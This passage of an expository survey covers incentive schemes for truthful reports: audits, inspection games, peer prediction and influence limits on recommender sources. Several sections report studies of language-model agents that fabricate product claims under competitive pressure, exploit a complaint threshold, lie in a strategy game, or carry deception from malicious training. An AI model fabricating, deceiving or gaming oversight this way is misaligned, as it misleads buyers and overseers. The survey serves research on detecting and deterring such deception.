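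*Detecting Profitable Deviations* (Rahman, 2011) proves the general result for a principal who sets payments using an agent's reports and any outside information that may be correlated with what the agent knows. Payments can enforce the desired behaviour if and only if "every infinitesimally detectable deviation is at most infinitesimally profitable". With finitely many possible observations and reports, this means that no undetectable strategy of false reporting can be profitable. The infinitesimals matter when there are infinitely many possible lies. A lie that gains 1 and raises the chance of a breakdown by *d* requires a fine of at least 1/*d*. If the agent can make *d* as small as it likes and still gain 1, no finite fine deters every lie.

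The theorem does not limit the size of payments. When the deposit is limited, a lie can be detectable and still profitable, as it was with the deposit of 40 for any *p* below 0.2.

The evidence often consists of other agents' reports. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024) studies players who act, privately observe signals about one another's actions and then send public messages. Its detectability condition covers cases where a player can change its action, its way of reporting or both without changing the probabilities of everyone's messages. Any such change must lower the player's payoff in the current round by at least some fixed amount. A similar condition covers changes that can't be clearly traced to one player or another from the messages.

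Together with some conditions on payoffs, these are enough for a *folk theorem*. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain nearly any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The attribution condition matters in practice because, where it fails, a mechanism may have to sanction both sides of a dispute, as Jurca and Faltings' does.

Auditors can lie too. If all reporters are honest, an auditor that never looks and always writes "clean" leaves the same record as a diligent one, so it can avoid the effort of auditing without its lie being detected. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) proposes a contract that gives monitors an incentive to do the work even when their observations are private and take effort to make. The paper emphasises *virtual enforcement*, which means getting behaviour as close as desired to the target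 without reaching it exactly.

A few false reports help because they give the auditor something to find. A designer could plant reports known to be false in 5 percent of audits and pay the auditor 30 for each one it finds. Checking then earns the auditor an average of 1.5 per audit, which is more than the effort costs. The designer must also fine the auditor for flagging reports known to be true. Otherwise the auditor could collect the payments by flagging every report without checking.

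### Lying until caught

A penalty too low to prevent lying may still change when agents stop lying. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) analyses this for households with solar panels. Each household should pay for the electricity grid according to its total consumption, but the meter shows only consumption minus production. The household reports a total, which can't be below the meter reading, and pays for the amount it reports. It also pays a penalty of *r* times the difference between this report and its previous one.

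In the simplest version, the household always consumes the same amount *D*. In each round the meter shows all of *D* with probability *p* and zero otherwise. If many rounds remain and *p* = 0.1, the household's best strategy depends on the penalty rate as follows:

- Below about 5, it reports zero whenever it can, even after the meter has exposed it.
- Between about 5 and 10, it reports zero until the meter exposes it for the first time, then reports the truth from then on.
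- Above about 10, it is honest from the start.

Wu and colleagues call the middle strategy "lying-till-busted". After being caught, the household stays honest because it would pay the penalty twice if it lied again, once when its report dropped and again when the meter next exposed the lie.

The upper threshold follows from the average number of lies that get through. Lying until caught saves the household *D* in (1 − *p*)/*p* rounds on average. It pays the penalty *rD* once, unless the meter exposes it in the very first round, before it has filed a false report. The average penalty is therefore (1 − *p*)*rD*, which cancels the saving when *r* = 1/*p*. For a game of *T* rounds, the household is honest throughout if and only if

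$$r\ge\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p-p(1-p)^{T-1}}.$$

At *p* = 0.1, the required penalty is 19 for two rounds and about 10.6 for ten. Shorter games need a higher penalty because the household is more likely to reach the end before the meter exposes it.

A penalty for inconsistent reports can deter the first lie, but it also discourages liars from correcting their reports. A household that reported zero last time will report zero again whenever the meter allows it, however high the penalty rate is, because a correction triggers the penalty immediately. The penalty would also fall on an honest household whose consumption changed, which is why the basic model holds consumption fixed.

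No finite penalty can produce complete honesty if the meter may never reveal the exact total. Wu and colleagues offer an approximate guarantee instead. If the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and *D*, it reaches at least 90 percent of *D* one time in ten. In a long game, a penalty rate a little above 10 is then enough to get the household to report at least 90 percent of its consumption.

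### Why some lying survives inspection

So far we have assumed that the designer fixes the audit rate in advance and keeps to it. A receiver that decides case by case whether to audit may not keep to that rate. Once reporters are honest, checking wastes money, so the receiver stops checking, and lying becomes profitable again. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. In its equilibrium, the reporter sometimes lies and the receiver sometimes checks.

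Suppose the buyer can pay 0.2 for a check that always reveals whether an item is good. If a share *s* of "good" reports are false, trusting a report earns the buyer (1 − *s*) − 4*s*, and checking it first earns (1 − *s*) − 0.2. The two are equal at *s* = 0.05. If the reporter gains *V* = 10 from an undetected lie and loses *L* = 90 from a detected one, it is indifferent between lying and honesty when the buyer checks one report in ten. In equilibrium, 5 percent of "good" reports are false, and the buyer misses nine out of ten of those.

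Raising the penalty to 190 doesn't reduce lying. The share of false reports stays at 5 percent because it depends only on the buyer's own costs. The buyer now needs to check only one report in 20 to keep the reporter indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so slightly more lies go undetected than before. Halving the cost of a check, however, halves the share of false reports.

The buyer does better still if it can commit to checking just over 10 percent of reports, because a self-interested reporter then has no reason to lie. The buyer earns about 0.98 per "good" report instead of 0.75. It could commit by using a public random draw to choose which reports to check, or by paying an outside auditor in advance.

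*Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a sender and a receiver who both build reputations. The sender may be a type that is always honest, and the receiver may be a type that always checks. Everyone can see whether the receiver checked, but only a check reveals whether the sender lied. In the basic version, a detected lie ends the relationship. The receiver checks when its belief in the sender's honesty is low enough, and the sender lies only when its belief in the receiver's vigilance is low enough. In between, both randomise, so some deception persists.

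In a simplified case, the total rate of checks that leaves the sender indifferent between lying and telling the truth is (1 − δ)/δ, or about 0.053 at δ = 0.95. This is the earlier lost-business condition with *g* = *v*, because the future at stake is worth as much per round as one lie. Lukyanov also gives a formula for the level of trust at which the receiver should stop checking. His remarks on how that level changes with the cost of checking contradict the formula, so a designer should rederive it before using it.

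In the model, inspections become rarer as a sender's reputation for honesty grows, and expulsions cluster after bursts of inspection. Inspecting trusted senders less often saves the receiver effort on senders that are probably honest, but it also makes their lies the least likely to be detected.

### A penalty for trusted merchants

To make up for this, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that rises with reputation. They tested it on language-model agents that write product listings for competing merchants, using real catalogues with 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. Each merchant saw only some of its product's true attributes and could add others. The researchers counted an added attribute as fabricated if the full catalogue record didn't support it, but the simulated platform had no access to that record.

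Across four models released in 2024 and 2025, merchants told to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 percent under competitive pressure. Five other wordings of the instruction did no better overall. A warning that complaints would lower the merchant's reputation reduced the rate to 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash in one setting, but Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 81 and 72 percent. These figures partly reflect conflicting orders, because one of the two prompts that applied competitive pressure told the merchant that winning was its only objective, and the other told it to ignore generic disclaimers.

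The platform sees only complaints. Some misled buyers complain and so do a few satisfied ones, by mistake. Each merchant has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which affects its sales and gradually recovers by itself. If a share *D* of its buyers complain in a round, the platform subtracts

$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\;D-\tau)$$

from its reputation. Yang and colleagues call this rule CARP. The constant *c* sets the overall strength. The threshold τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, so that honest merchants don't pay for mistaken complaints. The factor 1 + λ*r* makes the same excess of complaints more costly for a merchant with a better reputation.

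Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so fewer of the buyers it misleads notice and complain. A fixed penalty would then deter trusted merchants least, although they reach the most buyers. In the experiments, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6, so the penalty for the same excess is 4.6 times as high at the top of the reputation scale as at the bottom. This would offset a 4.6-fold fall in the chance that a misled buyer complains.

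The offset is incomplete, however, because the factor has no effect on complaints below τ. Suppose 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and misled buyers complain 90 percent of the time about an unknown merchant but only 20 percent of the time about a top-rated one. The unknown merchant can then mislead about 3 percent of its buyers without penalty before its complaint rate reaches 0.075, while the top-rated merchant can mislead about 17 percent.

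#### What the penalty did

In Yang and colleagues' simulated markets with 30 merchants, the combined harm to buyers and honest sellers was lowest under CARP for all four models. Under CARP, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 96 percent under the beta reputation score, 91 percent under a strong flat penalty and 89 percent under CARP without the forgiven threshold. The beta score's long memory also dilutes recent complaints.

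But the penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants fabricated. Fabrication did change with SPARC, a short note that the software adds to a merchant's prompt after its reputation falls. Without mentioning honesty, the note tells the merchant that whatever it changed in its last listing is hurting it and that it should reverse the change. With this basic note, merchants went back to fabricating once their reputations recovered. A second version stays in the prompt after the merchant's reputation first falls and warns it not to reintroduce the change.

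To test the effect, Yang and colleagues gave other merchants a neutral note of similar length at the same moments, some with the penalty and some without. The neutral note had almost no effect in either case. Compared with merchants that received it without a penalty, those with the penalty and the lasting SPARC note had much lower fabrication rates, measured as a share of added attributes. The intervals are 95 percent confidence intervals over 30 simulated markets:

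- The rate fell by 0.57 ± 0.03 and 0.62 ± 0.04 for the two models that fabricated most, Gemma and Llama. They settled at 0.16 and 0.20 respectively.
- It fell by 0.17 ± 0.04 and 0.34 ± 0.04 for the two closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants restrain themselves out of self-interest once lying costs them sales. The evidence for this is weaker than the intervals suggest. No group received the SPARC note without the penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of being told to reverse the last change. Merchants that lost sales but didn't get the note behaved almost as before, although the deterrence formulas assume that a self-interested agent will respond to such a loss.

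So a penalty may need to come with an explanation before a language-model agent responds to it. Stating the rule permanently in the prompt was much less effective than SPARC and left fabrication near 0.5. A platform could perhaps send its own note after each penalty, but a merchant's owner could filter it out. CARP would still reduce a liar's sales as its reputation fell, which limits the harm without deterring the lie. It is unclear how well CARP does this alone, because the comparison between penalties used merchants equipped with SPARC.

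#### Gaming the threshold, and what the design assumes

A merchant that knows about the forgiven threshold might try to stay just below it. Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly rational liar could cause harm of only 0.023 this way, on a scale where 1 means every buyer was misled. The figure rises to 0.088 if misled buyers complain only 30 percent of the time, and to 0.125 if the rate of mistaken complaints quadruples to 20 percent. The protection fails when complaints from misled buyers are barely more frequent than mistaken ones.

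Language-model merchants instructed to exploit the threshold fabricated far too much and lost their reputations, but still caused harm of 0.24 to 0.35, over ten times what the rational liar would have caused. A bound calculated for a rational, profit-seeking liar therefore doesn't cover one that exploits the threshold badly.

CARP also assumes that nearly honest sellers are the largest group, which a platform would have to check. The platform uses the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints. If it uses the complaint rate at the 20th percentile and 90 percent of sellers are lying, that rate belongs to a liar, and the threshold rises to allow it. Yang and colleagues suggest using a lower percentile when liars are common, but the platform would need some idea of how common they are.

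The other assumption is that detection falls as reputation rises. Yang and colleagues chose the size of this drop rather than measuring it, because complaints alone don't reveal how many buyers were misled. They suggest that future work use audits to estimate it. Until someone does, the value of 3.6 for λ applies only to their simulation. False complaints from rivals would be a further problem, discussed in a later section.

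### Visible records without a fixed penalty

Publishing each agent's record of truthfulness is simpler than designing a penalty. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, using a game with 20 GPT-5-mini agents. The agents build up industry and armies, draw on a shared biosphere and may attack their neighbours. Before each turn, an agent can announce whom it will attack, if anyone. The announcement counts as a lie if the agent's next action doesn't match it.

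By this measure, 44 percent of announcements were lies when agents were not told they could lie, and 65 percent were lies when the prompt allowed it. Most lies were empty threats or attacks on a different target from the one announced. Showing agents their neighbours' records of truthfulness had little effect on the overall rate of lying. It reduced only "backstabbing", in which an agent promises peace and then attacks, and this made up no more than about 2 percent of announcements in any condition.

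The records may still have helped the agents that read them. With records visible, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40 to 54 percent when the prompt didn't mention lying, and from 46 to 61 percent when it allowed lying. The biosphere ran out in 13 percent of runs without visible records and in none with them. Bhandary and colleagues don't establish how the records had this effect, but agents could have used them to decide which threats to take seriously.

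The deterrence condition may explain why the lying continued. Detection was almost certain, because each false announcement contradicted the agent's next action. But the rules attached no penalty to a bad record, so *L* was only whatever loss the neighbours chose to impose. Each agent could see its neighbours' records but apparently had to infer that they could see its own. Some of the lies may have been honest changes of plan. An agent that meant to attack and then decided against it counts as a liar here, and the threat of punishment would give it a reason to attack anyway.

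## Paying reporters for agreement when the truth is never seen

The penalties described so far work only if something reveals the lie, such as an auditor, a meter or an unhappy buyer. Sometimes nothing does so in time, and the only evidence about a report is what other reporters say about the same item. *Peer prediction* pays each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proved in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that such payments can make honesty a reporter's best choice if the other reporters are honest.

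Paying reporters simply for matching each other can reward lying. In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are high quality, and a reporter gets a good impression of 85 percent of those and 45 percent of the others. After a bad impression, a reporter still expects the next one to have a good impression with probability 0.54, so it is more likely to match by saying "good".

Miller and colleagues instead pay for the forecast that a report implies:

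1. The scheme uses the first report and Bayes' rule to forecast the second. After "good", it puts the chance of another "good" at 0.71. After "bad", it puts that chance at 0.54.
2. When the second report arrives, the scheme pays the first reporter the logarithm of the probability it had given to that report.

The logarithm is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the true probabilities earn the highest average score. A reporter therefore wants the scheme to make the right forecast, which it does when the report is honest. After a bad impression, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false "good" scores −0.75. Adding a constant can make the payments positive, and multiplying them can cover the effort of inspecting.

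The proof requires that different observations lead to different forecasts of the other report. The scheme also needs figures for how common each quality is and how often each quality produces each impression, and the reporters must accept those figures. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to reduce this need for prior knowledge. One is to ask the reporters how their observations are related, and the other is to have each reporter judge many similar items.

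### Subtracting chance agreement

Suppose two reporters inspect items in our buyer's market, where half are good. Each independently sees the right grade 80 percent of the time. Two honest reporters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If one of them inverts what it sees, they agree with probability 0.32. So when one reporter is honest, the other does best by being honest too, even if the scheme only pays for matches. But two reporters that always say "good" agree with probability 1 without inspecting anything.

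Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013 that uses several items. The scheme pays 1 if the two reports on the same item match, and subtracts 1 if the first reporter's report on a second item matches the other's report on a third. Reports on different items can match only by chance or because the reporters favor the same answer. Applied to our example, the average payments are:

| Reporters' behavior | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Average payment |
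|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| One honest, one inverts | 0.32 | 0.5 | −0.18 |
| One honest, one always says "good" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both invert | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

With two grades, honesty pays more than any other strategy except everyone swapping the labels, which pays as much. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this result also assumes that any two reporters' observations are positively correlated.

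*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to more grades with the *correlated agreement* mechanism, which counts two reports as agreeing if their grades occur together more often than by chance. No equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than reporting without looking. The designer needs to know only which pairs of grades are positively correlated, and a version that learns this from many reports gives nearly the same guarantee.

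Some lies may not reduce a reporter's pay. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two grades have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. Suppose one reporter's "good" and "fair" grades are each positively correlated with another's "good" and "fair" grades, but not with "bad". The mechanism then treats "good" and "fair" as agreeing, so a reporter who calls every fair item good earns as much as an honest one.

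### What the guarantee requires

In the two-grade example, honesty is an equilibrium under the following conditions:

- The other reporters are honest. Some deviation is tolerable, since a reporter facing a share *m* of inverters earns 0.18(1 − 2*m*) by being honest. Honesty stops being the best reply when half of the others invert.
- Reports on the same item are correlated through its quality, and reports on different items are independent.
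- Each reporter applies the same rule to every item.
- A reporter knows nothing else that would help it predict the other reports. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. She may earn more by shading her report towards their view.
- The reporter gains less from lying than it loses in payments.

The last condition can be expensive to meet. Suppose a seller offers an inspector 5 for each false "good". If the inspector's peers are honest, lying changes the inspector's average payment from 0.18 points to −0.18. For the loss of 0.36 points to outweigh the bribe, each point must be worth at least about 13.9. An honest inspector would then earn 2.5 per report, but even perfect information is worth only 0.5 per item to the buyer.

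Miller and colleagues avoid this expense by having each reporter fund another's payment, which requires at least three reporters. The payments then add up to zero. When all the reporters are equally good, honest reporting earns them nothing on average, so they need some other reason to take part.

### Agreement on a cheap feature

Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for always giving the same report, but not the reward for agreeing on something irrelevant. Suppose both inspectors skip the inspection and say "good" whenever an item's serial number is even. They always agree on the same item and agree half the time on different ones, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, almost three times the honest payment.

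Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness is general. They consider schemes that pay only on the basis of the reports and don't know how the reporters' observations are distributed. When observing quality takes effort and the reporters also share a signal that takes none, every such scheme has cases in which all of them would do better by reporting that signal instead.

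The proof relies on the fact that a scheme of this kind can't detect which of two signals it is eliciting. Suppose the designer wants a signal that requires inspection, but another signal is available without inspecting and pays at least as well. Honest reporters then earn no more than they would by reporting the other signal, and they also have to inspect.

The theorem doesn't cover the 2005 scheme, whose designer knows how often honest reporters should agree and would notice perfect agreement. But a group could hide its coordination by having each member report the serial number's parity and independently flip the answer 20 percent of the time. Their reports would then have exactly the same probabilities as honest ones, so the lie couldn't be detected from the reports alone, and the group would earn the same payment as honest reporters without inspecting.

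Real graders might find other shortcuts. Gao and colleagues mention that students can judge an essay by its length, formatting or grammatical errors. They call the experimental evidence on peer prediction mixed, because participants reported truthfully in some studies and colluded on uninformative answers in another.

### Checking a few reports against the truth

One remedy is to check some reports against those of a trusted inspector. Gao and colleagues found that a designer who can do this often gets better results by dropping peer prediction entirely. Their simpler scheme pays a fixed amount for an unchecked report. It pays for a checked report using the same formula as before, with the inspector's reports in place of a peer's.

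Suppose that the trusted inspector is always right and that an ordinary reporter spends 0.03 on each inspection. An honest reporter earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average when checked, and one that reports the serial number earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the scheme checks a share *p* of reports, honest inspection is worthwhile when 0.3*p* ≥ 0.03, so *p* must be at least 0.1. In general,

$$p \ge \frac{c}{H-S},$$

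where *c* is the cost of inspecting, *H* is what an honest reporter earns on average when checked and *S* is the most it could earn when checked without inspecting. Honesty is then a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best whatever the other reporters do.

If the designer keeps the peer payments for unchecked reports, reporters each earn 0.3*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) − 0.03 when everyone is honest and 0.5(1 − *p*) when everyone uses the serial number. Honesty earns more only if *p* is at least 0.35/0.62, or about 0.56. Adding peer prediction therefore raises the required share of checks from 10 percent to 56 percent.

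Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the simpler scheme never needs more checks than the combined one. They verified that these conditions hold for every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that works without prior knowledge of the observations. The combined scheme can need more checks because they must outweigh the reward for coordinating on the free signal, a reward that a fixed payment doesn't offer.

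The cost of checking depends on the trusted inspector's fee and accuracy. If the inspector charges 0.2 per item, checking 10 percent of reports costs an average of 0.02 per report. If the inspector is right only 90 percent of the time, an honest reporter's average payment when checked falls to 0.24, and the required share of checks rises to 12.5 percent. Larger payments would allow fewer checks, as larger penalties do for audits. Gao and colleagues leave payments out of their cost comparison because they have in mind rewards such as course grades and online badges, but a designer who pays in money would have to include them.

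Gao and colleagues also describe a way to check only some reporters against trusted reports. De Alfaro and colleagues arrange students in a tree, check the top layer against trusted grades, and score each lower layer against its peers. If the top layer has enough incentive to be honest, honesty becomes the only equilibrium in every layer. However, all the students have to know which layer they are in.

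### Language models as reporters

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Their models write free-form answers, so a scheme can't just count matches. Instead, a separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The model that supplied the second answer earns

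$$\log \Pr(\text{target}\mid\text{source})-\log \Pr(\text{target}),$$

where the source is its own answer and the target is the answer that the expert tries to predict. An answer that doesn't help the expert earns nothing, so the second term does the same job as subtracting chance agreement.

Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that malicious training had made less truthful and trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert used for scoring had only 0.135 billion parameters and no special training. In a separate comparison, models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger.

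These results are encouraging for weak supervision, but the theory behind them has the limits described above. The first theorem states that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. It assumes that all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that each model has one private answer to report or distort. It doesn't cover models that also share an irrelevant signal. In our market, two honest inspectors would each score about 0.07 under this rule, while two that reported the serial number's parity would each score about 0.69 if the expert had learned that their reports always match.

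A second theorem allows different beliefs if there are many models and experts, with beliefs drawn independently from one population. Suppose there are four possible answers and both of the theorem's measures of disagreement equal 1. If the designer accepts a gain from lying of up to 0.1 and a 5 percent chance that the guarantee fails, the formula requires about 1,470 models and as many experts. The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, so its success doesn't follow from this theorem.

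*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards models for a different measure of shared information. With two possible answers, the reward is proportional to the square of the determinant of a two-by-two table of how often each pair of answers occurs. The determinant is the product of the two agreement frequencies minus the product of the two disagreement frequencies. For two honest inspectors in our market it is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09, and for two who always say "good" it is zero.

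If one inspector inverts its reports, the determinant becomes −0.09, and squaring it gives the same reward as honesty. The proof therefore shows that no strategy earns a higher reward than honesty, but relabeling the answers can earn the same one. A few items of known quality would reveal which inspector had swapped the labels.

#### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models may also agree because they share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was 0.97 for two related Llama models and above 0.99 for one pair from different companies with no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so using better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

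Later work found similar patterns in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

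Peer prediction rewards such shared errors. Suppose both inspectors are still right 80 percent of the time, but when one is wrong the other is also wrong with probability *s*. They agree with probability 0.6 + 0.4*s*, so each earns 0.1 + 0.4*s* after subtracting 0.5 for chance agreement. This is 0.18 when their errors are independent (*s* = 0.2) and 0.5 when their errors are identical (*s* = 1). An independent inspector that is right 95 percent of the time would earn only 0.27 when paired with one of them. A reporter can therefore earn more by running the same model as its peers than by inspecting more accurately.

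A designer could compare only models from different developers, although the pair with no known connection suggests that this isn't always enough. Checks against the truth avoid the problem because the trusted inspector doesn't share the models' errors. (A later section covers limits on groups of similar agents.)

### Clients who build a reputation for complaining

Peer prediction also fails when a provider decides separately how to treat each client. If one client's pizza arrives cold, we can then infer little about whether the next client's will be hot, so their honest reports needn't be correlated. The Jurca and Faltings mechanism introduced earlier relies instead on returning clients and on sanctioning both sides of a disputed complaint.

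The bound on false reports comes from how much cheating a client would tolerate before going elsewhere. A hot pizza is worth 2 to her. Delivery costs 1, while a restaurant charges 1.2 but always serves the pizza hot. She gains 1 from a hot delivery and 0.8 at the restaurant, and loses 1 when she pays for a cold delivery. If a share γ of her orders are cold pizzas that she reports as hot, she gains at most (1 − γ) − γ per order. She would switch to the restaurant if this fell below 0.8, so γ can't exceed 0.1.

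In general, when honest failures are rare enough, the bound is the extra price of the alternative divided by the value of good service, here 0.2/2. If the restaurant charged 1.1, the bound would be halved. The proof covers only the Pareto-efficient equilibria, in which clients never complain, so increasing the provider's penalty for a complaint does not change the bound.

The penalty does matter if the provider suspects that a client will always complain about bad service, whatever it costs her. A self-interested client can then imitate that kind of client. In the example, each complaint costs her a fine of 0.01 and costs the provider 2.5. As she keeps complaining, he becomes more confident that she will complain about the next cold pizza too, and eventually he stops delivering them.

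Jurca and Faltings calculate how long this can take. With a discount factor of 0.95, cheating can be worthwhile only while the provider puts the chance of a complaint at no more than about 0.63. If he initially believes with probability μ that the client always complains honestly, he will pass off at most ln μ / ln 0.63 (rounded down) cold pizzas as hot. The limit is three pizzas for μ = 0.2 and one for μ = 0.4.

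When a single complaint is enough, a client has little reason to tolerate cheating. The bound on the share of false reports after the first becomes

$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon}{\delta\,P},$$

where δ is the discount factor, ε is the client's fine and *P* is the price. The example's values give about 0.0005, or one false report in 2,000 (the paper prints 0.005). A smaller fine lowers the bound further because it makes honest complaints cheaper.

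A malicious client might falsely complain about hot pizzas to hurt the provider. The provider knows the pizza was hot, so if he doesn't expect honest clients to make mistakes, the first false complaint shows him that she is malicious. He can then stop making an effort on her orders and refund them, which brings no penalty. If he does expect mistakes, he will tolerate false complaints as long as serving her is profitable. At a profit of 0.19 per order and a penalty of 2.5 per complaint, she could falsely complain about up to roughly 7.6 percent of her orders. This protection works only if she can't return under a new name.

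Unlike peer prediction, the mechanism doesn't give clients a reason to coordinate their reports, since each complaint does the same damage whether or not others complain. But it requires repeated dealings. Jurca and Faltings consider it suitable for some supply chains but not for general online retail, where clients seldom buy from the same seller twice.

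## Limiting how much any one source can move a decision

Penalties and peer payments don't restrain a reporter that will lie regardless of them, perhaps because it is malicious or its software is faulty. A receiver can still limit the damage by controlling how far each source can move its decisions. It can do this without identifying the liars, but it must eventually learn how its decisions turned out.

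The simplest limit is a fixed cap on each source's influence. If each of 1,000 sources can raise an estimate by at most 0.001, ten liars together can raise it by at most 0.01. But the cap also limits a source that has been right a hundred times, so the receiver wastes most of what its best sources know. Better rules let a source's influence grow as it proves useful.

### The Influence Limiter

Recommender systems use other people's ratings to predict whether a user will like an item, which gives sellers an obvious reason to plant false ratings. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a defence they introduced in 2007, the Influence Limiter. The raters are the reporters here, and the user who gets the predictions is the receiver. The designer chooses *n*, the number of identities an attacker might control, and *c*, the total damage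 to tolerate. The rule then works as follows:

1. Each rater starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*.
2. When a rating arrives, the system shrinks its effect on the prediction until the largest error it could add is no more than the rater's allowance.
3. When the user later rates the item, the system compares the error of the prediction just before and just after the rater's contribution. It adds any improvement to the rater's allowance and subtracts any damage.

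A rater can never lose more than its allowance, so its net damage over all items is at most *c*/*n*, and *n* identities together do at most *c*. The proof makes mild technical assumptions about the attack but none about how many raters are honest. A rater gains the most influence by rating honestly.

If *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, each newcomer has an allowance of 0.001. Suppose the system predicts the chance that an item is good and measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a good item and 0 for a bad one. The prediction starts at 0.5, so the error starts at 0.25. A newcomer that calls the item good can raise the prediction only to about 0.501, because if the item is bad, the error will then be 0.251, which is the original error plus the newcomer's full allowance. If the item is good, the error falls by almost 0.001 and the newcomer's allowance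 nearly doubles. The table follows a rater that correctly rates a series of good items, each with a starting prediction of 0.5.

| Correct ratings so far | Allowance | Highest prediction it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.530 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.676 |
| 10 | 0.551 | 0.895 |
| 11 | 0.790 | 1 |

After 11 correct ratings, the limit no longer restricts the rater. It could now push a bad item's prediction from 0.5 to 1, which does damage of 0.75. But its earlier ratings reduced the total error by 0.789, so it would still have helped slightly over all 12 items. The limit bounds only this net damage, so it does little to protect a receiver whose twelfth decision matters far more than the other eleven. This problem comes up again with agents that earn trust in order to abuse it.

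The bound limits squared error, so a designer who cares about money should also measure error by the receiver's financial losses. Our buyer purchases an item only if the chance that it is good exceeds 0.8. Raising a bad item's prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the squared error from 0.25 to 0.64, which uses up 0.39 of the attacker's total of 1. A thousand new identities can therefore cause two bad purchases, which together cost the buyer 8. If honest raters have raised a good item's prediction to 1, lowering it to 0.8 uses up only 0.04, so the same identities could instead block about 25 good purchases, each worth 1.

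#### The cost to honest raters

The Influence Limiter also holds back honest newcomers, since nothing yet distinguishes them from liars. Without the limit, the rater in the table would have reduced the error by 0.25 on each of its first 11 items, or 2.75 in total. With the limit, the rater reduced it by only 0.79, so the receiver missed out on an error reduction of about 2.0. With *n* = 1,000,000, the rater would need 21 correct ratings instead of 11, and the loss would be about 4.5. Multiplying the number of identities by a thousand adds only about ten ratings because the allowance roughly doubles with each correct rating. Resnick and Sami prove in general that the information discarded from each honest rater is at most of order log(*n*/*c*).

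*The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008) shows that no rule can do better than this order of magnitude in the worst case. The proof uses attackers that guess at random. If 1,000 identities guess whether items are good and each guess has an even chance of being right, about one of them will get the first ten right. A receiver that gives a source a lot of influence after ten correct ratings will therefore give it to a guesser as well as to the experts. With a million identities, it takes about 20 correct ratings to reduce the expected number of lucky guessers to one.

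If an attacker can create any number of identities, no track record is long enough to rule out luck, because one of those identities could have built it by chance. A recommender could then stay robust only by ignoring everything honest raters report. The designer therefore has to limit the number of identities, for example by making them difficult or expensive to create.

#### Effects on later predictions

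The Influence Limiter scores a rating only by the immediate change in the prediction. Recommender systems usually use a well-known algorithm to combine ratings, so an attacker can foresee how its rating will affect how the system interprets later ones. It could submit a rating that hardly moves the prediction but causes the system to misinterpret the next honest rating. The error appears only when the honest rating arrives, so the honest rater loses allowance for it. Resnick and Sami note that traders in prediction markets can also mislead later traders, but that the threat is more acute in recommender systems. Their bound of *c* doesn't include this kind of damage.

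### Weighted votes

A receiver can also start by trusting all its sources equally, then reduce the weight of those that turn out to be wrong. In the standard *weighted majority* method, each source says "good" or "bad", and the receiver follows the side with the greater total weight. When it learns the truth, it halves the weight of every source that was wrong. Yu and Singh applied a version of this method in 2003 to sources that report on other agents' reliability.

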